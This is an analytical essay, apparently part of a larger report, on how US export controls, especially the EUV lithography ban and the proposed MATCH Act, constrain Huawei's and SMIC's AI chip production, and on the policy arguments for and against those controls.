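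## Separating what the lack of EUV prevents from what it makes dearer

A developer using only Chinese-made chips would probably be a year or more behind the American frontier, but the lack of EUV machines explains only part of that lag. The United States also restricts China's purchases of HBM, AI chips and many other chipmaking tools. To isolate the effect of EUV, suppose that ASML could sell the machines to China while every other control stayed in place.

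Ending the ban on EUV sales to China now would probably do little for China this decade. ASML makes only about 70 EUV machines a year, according to The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*, and Samsung recently ordered about 20. SMIC would have to wait for delivery and develop a new process, and Huawei would have to design chips for it. If delivery took a year and the rest took two or three, both of which are guesses, the first Ascend chips made with EUV would arrive around 2030.

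The effect would be larger if the ban had never existed. In 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government stopped ASML's first EUV sale to China at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). If SMIC had been using EUV machines for several years, it might now have a process almost as dense as TSMC's best.

### What EUV would have added in each year

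Epoch AI puts the density of SMIC's N+3 at about 113 million transistors per square millimetre. The figure for N3P, the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips, is about 224 million. Suppose that EUV had closed this gap, and that twice the density made each Ascend twice as fast. The table applies that doubling to Epoch AI's estimates of what Huawei can make with Chinese HBM alone:

| Year | Without EUV, H100e | Share of Nvidia's output | With twice the speed per chip, H100e | Share of Nvidia's output |
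|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 120,000 | 0.5% | 240,000 | 1% |
| 2028 | Just under 1 million | 1% | Just under 2 million | 2% |
| 2030, optimistic scenario | 12–18 million | 12–18% of 2028 output | 24–36 million | 24–36% of 2028 output |

Huawei could probably get much of the 2026 gain without EUV. At a 35% yield, making all the Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects this year would take only about 3,600 wafers a month. Putting four logic dies in each package instead of two would raise that to only 7,200 wafers. Huawei hasn't done so, perhaps because the memory couldn't supply data fast enough to use the extra compute, or because larger packages are harder to assemble. Yields may also be much lower than 35%, in which case SMIC has few wafers to spare and EUV would already matter more than the table implies.

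DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, seems to favor that last explanation. udn's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增* reports that he told investors production capacity would be the main constraint on Chinese AI chips from 2026 to 2028, and that he singled out the shortage of advanced-process capacity. But Liang buys finished chips, and a buyer would see the same shortage whether logic or memory caused it. The wafer arithmetic and Huawei's decision to sell a version without HBM are better evidence, and they point to memory as the limit for now.

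Epoch AI expects that by 2028 Nvidia's lead in memory supply will shrink while its lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows. EUV would then matter more than it does now, because denser logic would narrow the gap in computing power per gigabyte. Still, doubling the speed of each Huawei chip would leave Huawei with about 2% of Nvidia's output.

EUV could make a large difference around 2030, if Chinese memory production grows as fast as in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario. In that scenario, Huawei's chip has eight times the arithmetic speed of the Ascend 950. Without much denser transistors, Huawei would have to get most of that gain by putting far more silicon in each package. That may be too difficult, so Huawei might not be able to build the chip without EUV.

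### Chinese memory without EUV

Memory makers also use lithography, so the EUV ban could be holding back HBM. Samsung and SK Hynix are buying EUV machines for their memory factories. CEIAS estimates that CXMT is three to four years behind the leading memory makers.

CXMT can still advance with DUV. SemiAnalysis engineers took apart a Huawei phone and found CXMT memory about as dense as the third generation of other manufacturers' 10 nm-class memory (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026, *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*). Samsung has produced its fourth generation in volume since 2022. CXMT began mass-producing its own next generation in September 2026, using multipatterning, according to VietTimes' *Mỹ chuẩn bị tung “đòn chí mạng”*.

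EUV would probably let CXMT fit more memory on each wafer and reach newer types of HBM sooner. But CXMT used only about 2% of its wafers for HBM at the end of 2025, and most of its current difficulty is in thinning, stacking and bonding the dies. If EUV raised memory per wafer by, say, 30%, that gain would be small next to the twentyfold increase in HBM wafers that SemiAnalysis forecasts from 2025 to 2028.

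The Korea Herald also reports that multipatterning puts CXMT under growing financial pressure. That is hard to reconcile with its operating margin of about 70% in early 2026. CXMT can pay for the extra steps while memory prices are this high, but it might struggle if they fell.

### How much of the gap per chip comes from the process

In 4-bit arithmetic Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the Ascend 950, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. Dividing Rubin's 35,000 TFLOPS by the Ascend 950's 2,000 gives the same figure, and a rough calculation can split it into parts:

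| Source of the gap | Factor |
|---|---|
| Transistor density | 2.0 |
| Logic area, assuming two dies of about 800 mm² against two of about 400 mm² | 2.0 |
| Everything else, including design, clock speed and power | 4.4 |
| All three multiplied | 17.5 |

If SMIC matched the density of N3P and nothing else changed, Nvidia's chip would be about 9 times as fast as Huawei's, down from 17.5 times. The lack of EUV might also explain some of the difference in die area, because Huawei probably chose small dies to improve yield. Even if EUV eliminated the differences in both density and area, Nvidia's chip would still be more than four times as fast. Some of that remaining gap also depends on the process, since better transistors can run faster on the same power, but much of it comes from Nvidia's design work.

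The 17.5 figure may also be too high for most of 2027. If the Ascend 960DT arrives early in the year at twice the 950's speed, as Huawei promises, Rubin would be about nine times as fast as the 960DT.

Huawei's plans for later chips depend mostly on packaging. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should be four times as fast as the 950, but Epoch AI expects the step from N+3 to N+4 to raise density by only 20%. The remaining 3.3-fold increase must come from more silicon or better design. If it all came from more silicon, each 970 would need about seven 400 mm² dies instead of two. The chip would be much faster, but the compute from each wafer would rise only from 12.6 to about 15 H100e. A package with more dies also has more connections that can fail, and each failure wastes more good silicon.

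Nvidia can enlarge its packages too. TSMC plans to offer packages that hold 14 full-size dies' worth of silicon in 2028, up from 5.5 in 2026. According to Epoch AI, the Ascend 970 will be the first Ascend chip to come close to the peak speed of Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024.

### Where DUV reaches its limit

Ahmad and Wagner found that the closest wires on N+3, which is made with DUV lithography, are 32.5 nm apart, compared with 36 nm in Intel's latest processors. They warn against reading much into that one measurement. Overall, N+3 is about as dense as TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process, and has the same spacing between transistor gates.

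The comparison with N6 is useful because TSMC could choose the best tools available. SMIC's N+3 reached the same density with DUV, so the lack of EUV didn't prevent production of chips of this class. It made the process more complicated, though, and Ahmad and Wagner judge N+3 worse than N6 on cost and maturity. TSMC also began with DUV at 7 nm and had the first customer design for an EUV version ready by October 2018 (Shilov, 2018, *TSMC*).

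Experts disagree about how much further SMIC can progress. David Dai of Bernstein says Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with their present tools, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. Ahmad and Wagner expect further progress from tighter design rules and from moving power wiring to the back of the chip, but they expect each step to add cost and risk. In a patent application discussed by chentfred in *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, SMIC chooses looser spacing and more freedom for designers over greater density, which may mean that it sees less to gain from shrinking.

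These positions differ less than they seem to. Even in the optimistic forecasts, SMIC stays at roughly half of TSMC's transistor density until 2030, so relying on DUV currently prevents SMIC from catching up but still allows slow progress.

### Extra steps and lost dies

At 5 nm, a manufacturer normally exposes a fine layer once or twice with EUV but at least four times with DUV, according to a press report reposted by SemiWiki. Chinese researchers have considered using six masks for a single layer.

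Using more DUV exposures doesn't always make a layer more expensive, because EUV machines are expensive to buy and run. In a cost comparison published by SemiWiki, two DUV exposures with separate etches are much cheaper than one EUV exposure, and four DUV exposures cost less than two EUV exposures. In the same comparison, two DUV exposures use half the energy of one EUV exposure, and four use just under 85% as much. These figures cover making the chips, not the electricity needed to run them.

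Chip engineers cited by Asia Times say instead that making 5 nm chips with DUV can cost several times as much. Both claims could be true, because SemiWiki's comparison covers the cost of drawing patterns, while a factory also has to pay for every die that a misaligned or defective layer ruins.

Published yield estimates vary a lot. The engineers thought SMIC might get 50% at 7 nm and 30–40% at 5 nm. Hindustan Times gives about 40% for advanced chips made with DUV, compared with the usual 80%. The Financial Times reported that SMIC's 7 nm yield was less than a third of TSMC's and that SMIC charged 40–50% more than TSMC for similar processes. TrendForce (2024) repeats the Financial Times figures, so the two articles are one source. None of the estimates comes with a die size, so they are hard to apply to the Ascend 950.

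### The cost of one H100-equivalent

The price premium is enough for a rough calculation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that TSMC charged $9,346 for a 7 nm wafer in 2020 and $16,988 for a 5 nm one. Adding 50% gives SMIC prices of about $14,000 and $25,500. N+3 is between 7 nm and 5 nm, so its price may be somewhere between these two. The table divides each price by the computing power that one wafer of Ascend 950 dies supplies:

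| Share of dies that work | H100e per wafer | Cost per H100e at the 7 nm price | Cost per H100e at the 5 nm price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 12.6 | $1,100 | $2,000 |
| 16% | 5.8 | $2,400 | $4,400 |
| 5% | 1.8 | $7,800 | $14,000 |

TSMC makes Nvidia's B300 on an improved 5 nm process. A $17,000 wafer would supply about 87 H100e if 80% of its 800 mm² dies worked, which is about $200 per H100e. Even with a 35% yield, Huawei therefore pays perhaps 6 to 10 times as much as Nvidia for the logic in one H100e. Much of that difference comes from Nvidia's faster design rather than from lithography.

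Yet logic is only a small part of the price. If a 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, one H100e of computing power costs about $40,000 on a 950DT, compared with about $12,000 on a B300. Logic wafers account for $900 to $1,800 of that $28,000 difference. HBM, packaging, profit and scarcity must explain most of the rest.

These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two. They use 2020 prices and leave out packaging losses. SMIC's reported premium might already include the cost of bad dies, and state support could let it sell chips for less than they cost to make. But the logic would have to be several times more expensive before it made up most of an accelerator's price. At a 5% yield, it could cost about $7,000 per chip, but the shortage of working dies would then be a worse problem than their cost.

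### Electricity and capital

Less efficient chips also cost more to run. Huawei's data centre at Horinger uses about 2.1 kW for each H100e, based on Epoch AI's estimates of its power and chips, while Nvidia's GB200 needs about 0.84 kW. At an illustrative price of 8 cents per kWh, the difference costs about $900 per H100e each year, or $4,400 over five years, which is significant but small next to the price of the chips. A fleet of a million H100e would need an extra 1.3 GW, which China can supply because it has plentiful electricity.

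Only part of the extra power is due to the process. Ahmad and Wagner found that an Apple phone core designed for efficiency does 20% more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while using 1 W, compared with 4.5 W for Huawei's. They attribute the gap to both SMIC's older class of process and Huawei's core designs.

China is also willing to spend heavily on factories. Its chipmakers bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+. They plan to raise advanced wafer output from about 30,000 a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by udn. At $14,000 each, 500,000 wafers a month would cost about $84 billion a year, roughly what Microsoft spent on AI in 2025. If a fifth of those wafers carried Ascend 950 dies and 35% of the dies worked, the working dies would supply about 15 million H100e a year,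 provided Huawei could get the memory.

Subsidies could therefore cover the extra cost of DUV at today's scale and perhaps at a much larger one. A private company without state support would find that cost harder to absorb, particularly if it had to compete with firms that can buy Nvidia's chips.

Money helps less with the other constraints. Twenty EUV machines, at $200 million to $300 million each, would cost less than half of what China spent on DUV machines, but ASML can't sell them to China. CXMT can buy equipment for HBM, but its engineers still need time to learn to stack dies reliably. SMIC can add production lines, but until it shortens its process, each wafer will still take about eight months to become a packaged Ascend, while Nvidia's customers get newer chips.

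### Stacking logic instead of shrinking it

Huawei's main plan to get around the density limit is LogicFolding, which splits a circuit between two layers of logic and bonds one on top of the other. The transistors stay the same size, but twice as many fit above each square millimetre of the package. Signals that would have crossed the die can take a short vertical path, which saves time and power. Huawei also wants to put memory directly above or below the logic, so that the two could exchange data across the whole face of the die instead of only along its edges.

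Huawei is trying the method on phone chips first. It reports that its first folded Kirin, from 2026, has 54% more transistors per unit of footprint and, depending on the voltage, either uses 41% less power or runs at a 13% higher clock speed. Huawei folded only the most critical parts of the chip.

An AI chip is much harder to fold than a phone chip. If Huawei bonds whole wafers together, some good dies will be paired with bad ones, and a folded chip needs both layers to work. With a 70% yield per layer, 49% of folded phone chips would work, before counting bonding failures. That would fall to 12% for 400 mm² dies with a 35% yield, and to only about 1% for 800 mm² dies. Huawei could avoid most of this loss by testing the dies first and bonding only the good ones, but it would have to place each die separately with great precision. An AI chip is also harder to cool, since a phone chip draws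 perhaps 10 W and an Ascend draws hundreds.

China has some advantages here. Its packaging industry is large, the memory maker YMTC already bonds wafers this way, and export controls don't cover most bonding tools. The controls do cover some tools for making vertical connections through the silicon, which become more important with three or more layers.

Huawei's first folded Ascend, the 990, is due in 2030. By then Nvidia may have been selling stacked chips for two years. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's Feynman generation to stack two layers of a 1.6 nm-class process in 2028. That would give it more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint, compared with 137 million for Huawei's unfolded chips. Huawei does not aim to reach 1.4 nm-equivalent density until 2031.

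LogicFolding also doesn't save wafers. Two layers of logic need twice as much silicon as one, so folding makes each chip faster but leaves the number of transistors per wafer about the same. It would help Huawei if speed per chip were the limit in 2030, but it would help much less than EUV if SMIC's wafer output were the limit.

### Chinese EUV machines

China is also trying to build its own EUV machine. A prototype in Shenzhen, completed in early 2025, can generate EUV light but hasn't made a working chip, according to a Reuters investigation described in Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. Former ASML engineers worked on it, using parts from older machines. The official target for working chips is 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

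The mirrors are among the hardest parts. Carl Zeiss takes months to make and align the mirrors for ASML's machines, and the Chinese institute developing replacements still can't match its accuracy. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV expert at Hanyang University in South Korea, told The Korea Herald that China might demonstrate the technology once but was unlikely to have a machine for mass production within ten years. He noted that Nikon and Canon, which once dominated lithography, never succeeded with EUV.

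Progress on light sources suggests a similar timescale. In the autumn of 2026 the startup Langdao Silex showed a source with more than 15 W of output, which it expects to commercialise in another three to five years. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* compares this with the sources in ASML's early machines, which delivered up to 11 W in 2012. The comparison may overstate Langdao's progress, because the company seems to measure the light where it is produced, before the mirrors lose some of it. Later ASML machines started with 125–150 W, which Tom's Hardware still considers far too little for high-volume production.

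TSMC's first customer chip using EUV was ready for production six years after those 11 W sources. At the same pace, China would reach that stage around 2032. It might go faster because it knows the method works and can study ASML's machines, or slower because it has to replace many foreign suppliers at once. A working chip from the Shenzhen prototype in 2028 would be an important achievement, but one machine that prints a few wafers would add almost nothing to Huawei's output.

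### The MATCH Act and the supply of DUV machines

DUV machines have so far been plentiful enough that memory, not lithography, limits Huawei. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, could change that. As introduced, it would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to anyone in China. It would also restrict equipment, spare parts and servicing for five companies, including SMIC, CXMT and Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

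By early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that lawmakers had also softened the part on servicing, so that ASML and other toolmakers would need American permission to maintain restricted machines but wouldn't be banned outright from doing so. If allies don't adopt matching rules, Washington would apply its own to foreign machines, and the Dutch government calls this reach beyond American borders "unacceptable", according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

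A ban on new DUV machines would take time to have much effect. Hindustan Times cites an estimate of 340 or more DUV machines in Chinese factories, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. As an illustration, if each advanced wafer needs 50 immersion exposures and each machine handles 200 wafers an hour around the clock, one machine supports about 2,900 finished wafers a month. SMIC would then need about 21 machines for 60,000 wafers a month, and the national target of 500,000 would take about 174.

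China could therefore expand its AI chip production for some time with the machines it has, but it would have to take many of them from other work. Memory makers also need these machines, and two of them, CXMT and YMTC, have reportedly stockpiled enough for three years of expansion.

China's own immersion machines could make up for some of the lost sales. A state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. At half the speed assumed for ASML's machines, those 25 would support about 36,000 advanced wafers a month. They still need testing and may not align repeated exposures accurately enough for N+3.

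Losing maintenance would reduce output sooner, with yields starting to fall within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+. VietTimes notes that multipatterning makes this worse because it works the machines harder and small errors add up over repeated exposures. If poor maintenance doubled the defect density, the yield of a 400 mm² die would fall from 35% to about 12%. SMIC could then make only about 850,000 Ascend 950s a year from 20,000 wafers a month, assuming that phone chips took half of the wafers and packaging ruined a fifth of the chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make more than that in 2026, so the supply of logic dies would become the limit on production.

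The timing could make this more serious. Hindustan Times reports that allies would have eight months to comply. If the bill became law in December 2026 and maintenance stopped eight months later, yields would begin to fall between mid-2028 and early 2029, just when Epoch AI expects memory to become less of a constraint. Losing maintenance would also affect CXMT's memory lines, so the processors and memory used in accelerators could become scarcer together.

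It is far from certain that servicing would stop. The softened bill lets American officials approve it, and they might do so for many factories. Chinese firms could also hire ASML's local staff and learn to maintain the machines themselves. But if DUV machines became scarce, the lack of EUV would hurt China more than it does now, because every extra exposure would use machine time that SMIC couldn't buy more of.

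## Weighing the arguments for and against the controls

Both sides of the export control debate mostly accept that Chinese developers are short of chips. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, reports that DeepSeek's founder puts China six to 18 months behind, mainly because it lacks computing power, not talent. Alibaba's Lin Junyang thinks American computing infrastructure is probably 10 to 100 times as large as China's, according to iTnews' *China is closing in on US technology lead despite constraints*. The two sides disagree about how long the shortage will last and whether the controls will prolong it or help China end it.

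### Quality times quantity

Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in the Biden White House, makes the most quantitative case for keeping them. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, he argues that the important number is the total computing power each side can make, which is chip quality times quantity. He assumes in Huawei's favour that it can link its chips without losing performance.

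In his CFR analysis, McGuire also assumed very high production for Huawei: 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Huawei's computing power would still fall from about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's chips are improving so much faster. He adds that even if Huawei made 100 times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, it would have less than half of Nvidia's computing power. On his figures, that would be 80 million chips, 20 times the 4 million that give 2%, so Huawei would reach about 40%.

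McGuire estimates that Huawei would need about 200 million chips to match Nvidia in 2027. At a 35% yield, each wafer would supply 25 Ascend 950s, so Huawei would need about 670,000 wafers a month, more than China hopes to make in 2030.

Epoch AI's later estimate supports McGuire's forecast for 2026, since it also puts Huawei just below 4%. His forecast for 2027 may be too low. He assumed Huawei would make only 950s that year, but it now plans to launch the 960DT in the first quarter. If all 4 million chips were 960s, twice as fast as the 950, Huawei's share would stay at about 4%.

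McGuire gives two reasons why China may not overtake foreign rivals in chips as it did in solar panels and electric cars. Nvidia and TSMC are investing at full speed, unlike many of the companies that China overtook, and Huawei's suppliers have to catch up without the best tools.

Harithas makes a better objection, that China doesn't need to match Nvidia's output to have one strong developer. McGuire accepts that China could support one serious competitor by concentrating its chips. But he has said that by 2027 or 2028 China might not have enough computing power to complete a frontier training run in a reasonable time. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, a 90-day run would need about 2 million H100e in mid-2027 and 10 million in mid-2028. China will have roughly 3.2 to 4.6 million inside the country at the end of 2026, including smuggled chips. McGuire's warning therefore looks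 premature for 2027 but plausible for 2028, unless the largest runs start growing more slowly.

### Slowing China without stopping it

Gregory Allen expects less from the controls, writing in a 2025 CSIS report that they can "at best slow and disrupt" China's efforts. He thinks they can still help the United States stay ahead if it prevents large-scale smuggling and keeps Huawei and SMIC from offering a viable alternative to Nvidia and TSMC, but he considers both exceedingly difficult.

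The United States did badly at preventing chip smuggling, at least through 2025, if Epoch AI's median estimate is about right. It has done better at limiting Huawei and SMIC, whose chips remain too scarce to replace Nvidia's.

Allen attributes much of DeepSeek's early success to mistakes in the first controls. American officials hadn't realised that Nvidia could slow a finished A100's links to other chips by blowing tiny fuses on it. Nvidia did this to make the A800, which it could legally sell to China. According to former officials, the administration understood the problem by December 2022 but didn't change the rule until October 2023.

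This is a good explanation of DeepSeek's V3, which trained on H800s bought under the same rule. It is weaker as a general defence of the controls, because a supporter could blame leaks for any strong Chinese model. A model trained entirely on Chinese-made chips would be a fairer test of the controls.

### Selling chips to keep China dependent

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that China should keep relying on American technology instead of developing chips outside American control, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. He has an obvious commercial interest, but the argument is serious. When a developer buys Nvidia's chips and writes its software for CUDA, Huawei loses a sale and a user who would have found faults in Huawei's software.

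Liang agrees with part of this. According to udn's *陸國產AI晶片落後美兩年 DeepSeek梁文鋒：卡在產能不夠*, he told investors that it would be hard for Chinese chips to replace Nvidia's in a normal market, but that Chinese firms all have to work with domestic chips because they can't buy Nvidia's. He thinks Nvidia is causing its own downfall.

But selling chips to China keeps it dependent on Nvidia only if Beijing lets companies buy them. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that selling China Nvidia's "fourth best" product would keep it dependent on American technology. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang and other senior officials found this insulting, udn reports, and regulators privately told companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips and publicly raised security concerns. Ding reportedly also warned large AI users that anyone who refused domestic chips was a traitor.

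Mike Kuiken, vice-chair of a commission that advises Congress on China, concludes that Beijing has already decided to "either steal the technology or build the technology, or both". Beijing's refusal to let in most of the H200s that Chinese companies had ordered supports his conclusion. The government won't accept dependence on foreign chips, even though the companies apparently would to get better ones.

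Huang's argument is also weaker while Huawei can sell every chip it makes, because Nvidia shipments then mostly add to China's computing power without taking customers from Huawei. The shipments could still lower the prices Huawei can charge and weaken the incentive to improve its software. McGuire adds that Washington couldn't take the chips back once China had them. If it stopped sales later, the effect would take years to appear. He also points out that American developers are short of chips, so a sale to China may leave one of them with fewer.

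The past year's events count against Huang's policy as a plan for 2027, but they can't show what would have happened if the United States had never restricted sales and Beijing had never had to worry about losing access.

### Whether the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking

*Innovation under Pressure* (2026), an article in *American Affairs*, argues that the controls added "rocket fuel" to China's toolmaking industry, because Chinese chip factories would otherwise have stayed reluctant to use inferior domestic tools. The article predicts that by 2028 every new Chinese factory will be able to operate with half its tools from domestic suppliers, even without state support, which would have been inconceivable in 2022.

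China's government was trying to build a chip industry long before the controls. It set up its main semiconductor fund, known as the Big Fund, in 2014, and made chips a priority in its industrial plan *Made in China 2025* a year later. But government money had not persuaded leading factories to give up better foreign tools, and losing access to those tools did change what they bought. The memory maker YMTC has had to work without American equipment since 2022, and CXMT since January 2025. As a result, CXMT has become an important test site for Chinese toolmakers.

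State support has also grown, which makes the effect of the controls harder to isolate. The Big Fund's third phase has 344 billion yuan ($47 billion), and a venture fund launched in late 2025 is meant to raise up to 1 trillion yuan. But corruption scandals have made officials slow to spend the Big Fund's money, so that money probably can't explain most of the change in factories' buying.

The claim is much weaker for AI chips than for tools. McGuire says that in 2019 Huawei designed what was, on paper, the world's most powerful AI chip, and TSMC made it. He adds that after the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, Huawei made no AI chips until 2024, and the next one was substantially worse. Chinese factories also still buy foreign DUV machines when they can, which suggests they don't yet consider the domestic ones good enough.

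The controls probably sped up China's independence in some tools while reducing the number of good AI chips it has now. Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, thinks tighter access could speed up Chinese chip development but says "it is going to take a while". China could also lose engineers in the meantime. A Shanghai investor cited in a Hindustan Times article said talent may follow the computing power to other jobs or other countries.

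### The claim that the bans aren't working

In *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, a 2026 podcast episode from the Council on Foreign Relations, Sebastian Mallaby tells McGuire that he supported the controls in 2022 but now has doubts. He says Chinese developers can still smuggle or rent chips and have produced good models. He also argues that even a lead of three to six months may not be worth much, because companies often take longer than that to put a model to use. A law firm, for example, has to secure the system against hacking and get its clients to accept AI working on their data.

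McGuire agrees that the controls have loopholes and wants the government to close them. The November 2026 rule has since partly done so by restricting rentals outside the United States. He also expects the same controls to hurt China more each year as training runs grow. He says faster deployment could not make up for a lead of 18 to 24 months.

In the simple model of the lag, a developer using only Chinese-made chips is 17 to 23 months behind, though efficient methods could bring the lag closer to a year. Mallaby is right that controls with large leaks have left only a short gap between the best Chinese and American models. His case will be much stronger if the gap stays short after the leaks close.

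The new rule's effects may take time to appear. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that American efforts to block distillation would affect some Chinese labs sooner, because intermediate releases depend on post-training. Limits on rented chips, he said, would mainly affect pre-training for the next flagship models. Models released in early 2027 may therefore provide little evidence of the rule's effects.

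### Efficiency and wide adoption

Mallaby's point about deployment resembles Chan's account of China's aims, in which using AI throughout the economy matters more than training the largest model. Jia Zijian, founder of the education company Inspired AI, told AFP that the new restrictions have barely affected firms that build AI into their products (*US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, The Straits Times). He said few of these firms train models, and those that do can manage without very high-end chips.

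Developers also keep finding ways to build capable models with less computing power. Z.ai says a new design lets its GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, match models with 2 to 3 trillion, according to The Business Times. Z.ai has a reason to make this claim while its larger GLM-5.5 is late, but even a much smaller gain would help a company that can't get enough chips.

But wide adoption also requires chips. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported in 2025 that the restrictions had hurt Chinese firms most when they tried to serve users. Moonshot admitted that its new Kimi K2 was very slow, and DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid the same problem. Both companies have limited their services again in 2026.

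The controls therefore hinder adoption as well as the training of very large models. Efficient models still give Washington a reason to consider policies beyond chip controls. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) argues that stopping the leaks won't fix a deeper problem with American competitiveness.

### What Liang and Huawei's leaders expect

In remarks to investors reported in July 2026, Liang said Chinese AI chips were two years behind American ones. He considered the shortage of production capacity the only real problem and expected it to ease considerably after about five years, which would be around 2031.

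Two years is much shorter than the gap between individual chips because Liang is comparing whole systems. Huawei won't have a chip as powerful as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, until the Ascend 960 arrives in 2027. Liang accepts that it takes four Huawei chips to do the work of one Nvidia chip, but thinks a large enough Ascend 950 system can replace Nvidia's GB200 or GB300 racks at a competitive price.

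Huawei has to make several chips to match each of Nvidia's, which makes the capacity problem more serious. Liang estimated that training a model as large as today's biggest would take about 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 Ascend 950s, according to Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks*. DeepSeek's planned cluster of 160,000 falls short of that 200,000. If a GB300 does eight to ten times as much training as a 950DT, as Cunningham estimates, DeepSeek would need 400,000 to 500,000 of Huawei's chips.

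Liang's optimism about the quality of Huawei's chips should be treated with some caution, because he was talking to investors and DeepSeek had just raised 50 billion yuan. His admission that capacity is a serious problem is more credible, because it was bad news for those investors. But he is acting on his view of the chips. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports that he has made training on domestic chips a major priority.

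Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, is more hopeful and thinks a Chinese firm is likely to become the world's leading AI company within three to five years. But he is also more worried about software, which he names as a main bottleneck along with production capacity and the lithography machines it depends on. Liang thinks the software problem is nearly solved.

Huawei's leaders are even more confident. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping in February 2025 that his worries about advanced chips had eased, and that he was leading more than 2,000 companies towards 70% self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028. That November he predicted a surplus of computing power and said that AI's value lay in its practical uses, according to Caixin's *Huawei’s Ren Downplays Chip Shortage, Touts AI for Industrial Value* (2025). China showed no sign of a surplus a year later,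 when Huawei had reportedly raised the 950DT's price by 60%.

Eric Xu, then Huawei's rotating chairman, claimed that its Atlas 950 system would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's NVL144 and that Huawei would be "ahead on all fronts" of Nvidia's 2027 system, according to zhangxinyue (2025). Huawei can win a comparison like this by putting more chips in each system. An Atlas 950 holds up to 8,192 chips, so all the Ascend 950s Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would fill only about 130 systems. Under McGuire's high production figures, Huawei would have about 600 systems by 2027, compared with almost 300,000 Nvidia racks.

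Huawei's top chip scientist, Liao Heng, expects Nvidia to run into physical limits as it adds more silicon and memory to each package. He says each side must build its own complete supply chain "to survive", according to Business Standard's *Nvidia may face physical limits in chip scaling*. If Beijing agrees with him, better terms from Nvidia are unlikely to end China's search for substitutes.

### A large share of too few chips

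UBS, a Swiss bank, expects Chinese chipmakers to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. Huawei's share roughly doubled in two years, to a fifth of the market in 2025, according to Everbright Securities, a Chinese broker. These figures may look like evidence that China will soon have enough chips of its own, but a market share reveals nothing about the size of the market:

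domestic share = domestic supply ÷ (domestic supply + foreign supply)

Suppose Chinese firms bought 400,000 H100e of domestic chips and 600,000 of foreign ones in 2025. If domestic supply rose to 900,000 by 2028 and foreign supply fell to 100,000, the domestic share would rise from 40% to 90%, but total supply would still be only 1 million H100e a year. If demand grew 2.5-fold a year, by 2028 it would be almost 16 times as high as in 2025.

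Beijing can raise Chinese chipmakers' share of the domestic market just by keeping Nvidia out. Chips that Chinese firms rent abroad aren't part of that market, so losing access to them would reduce the computing power available to developers without changing the share.

Counting chips also makes domestic supply look larger than it is. If 90 of every 100 chips were Huawei's, the rest were Nvidia's, and it took four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's, Chinese chips would provide 69% of the computing power. Some of the Huawei chips might also contain foreign memory.

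Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has warned that the company's shortage of computing power could worsen over the next two years. His warning and the UBS forecast could both prove correct. Falling prices and an end to rationing would be better signs that supply had caught up. The best sign would be Chinese companies choosing Huawei's chips when they were free to buy Nvidia's.

### Facts, forecasts and aims

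Some of these disagreements are about facts that outsiders could check with better data, such as how many working dies SMIC makes, who supplies the 950PR's memory and which chips DeepSeek uses to train V5. Others are forecasts, and each side has made at least one that events could contradict:

| Position | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Huawei will fall further behind Nvidia (McGuire) | Huawei's share of Nvidia's computing power rises for several years, using Chinese memory |
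| Controls slow China's progress (Allen) | A model trained only on Chinese-made chips is no further behind than earlier models trained on Nvidia's |
| Sales keep China dependent (Huang) | Beijing keeps Nvidia's chips out even when Washington allows their sale |
| Controls sped up Chinese chipmaking (*Innovation under Pressure*) | New Chinese factories still depend mainly on foreign tools in 2028 |
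| The bans aren't working (Mallaby) | The lag grows well beyond six months once the leaks close |
| Efficiency and adoption matter more than the largest models | Chinese firms keep rationing AI despite cheaper models, and businesses adopt it more slowly as a result |
| Capacity will ease in about five years (Liang) | Huawei's customers still face long waits and high prices in 2031 |

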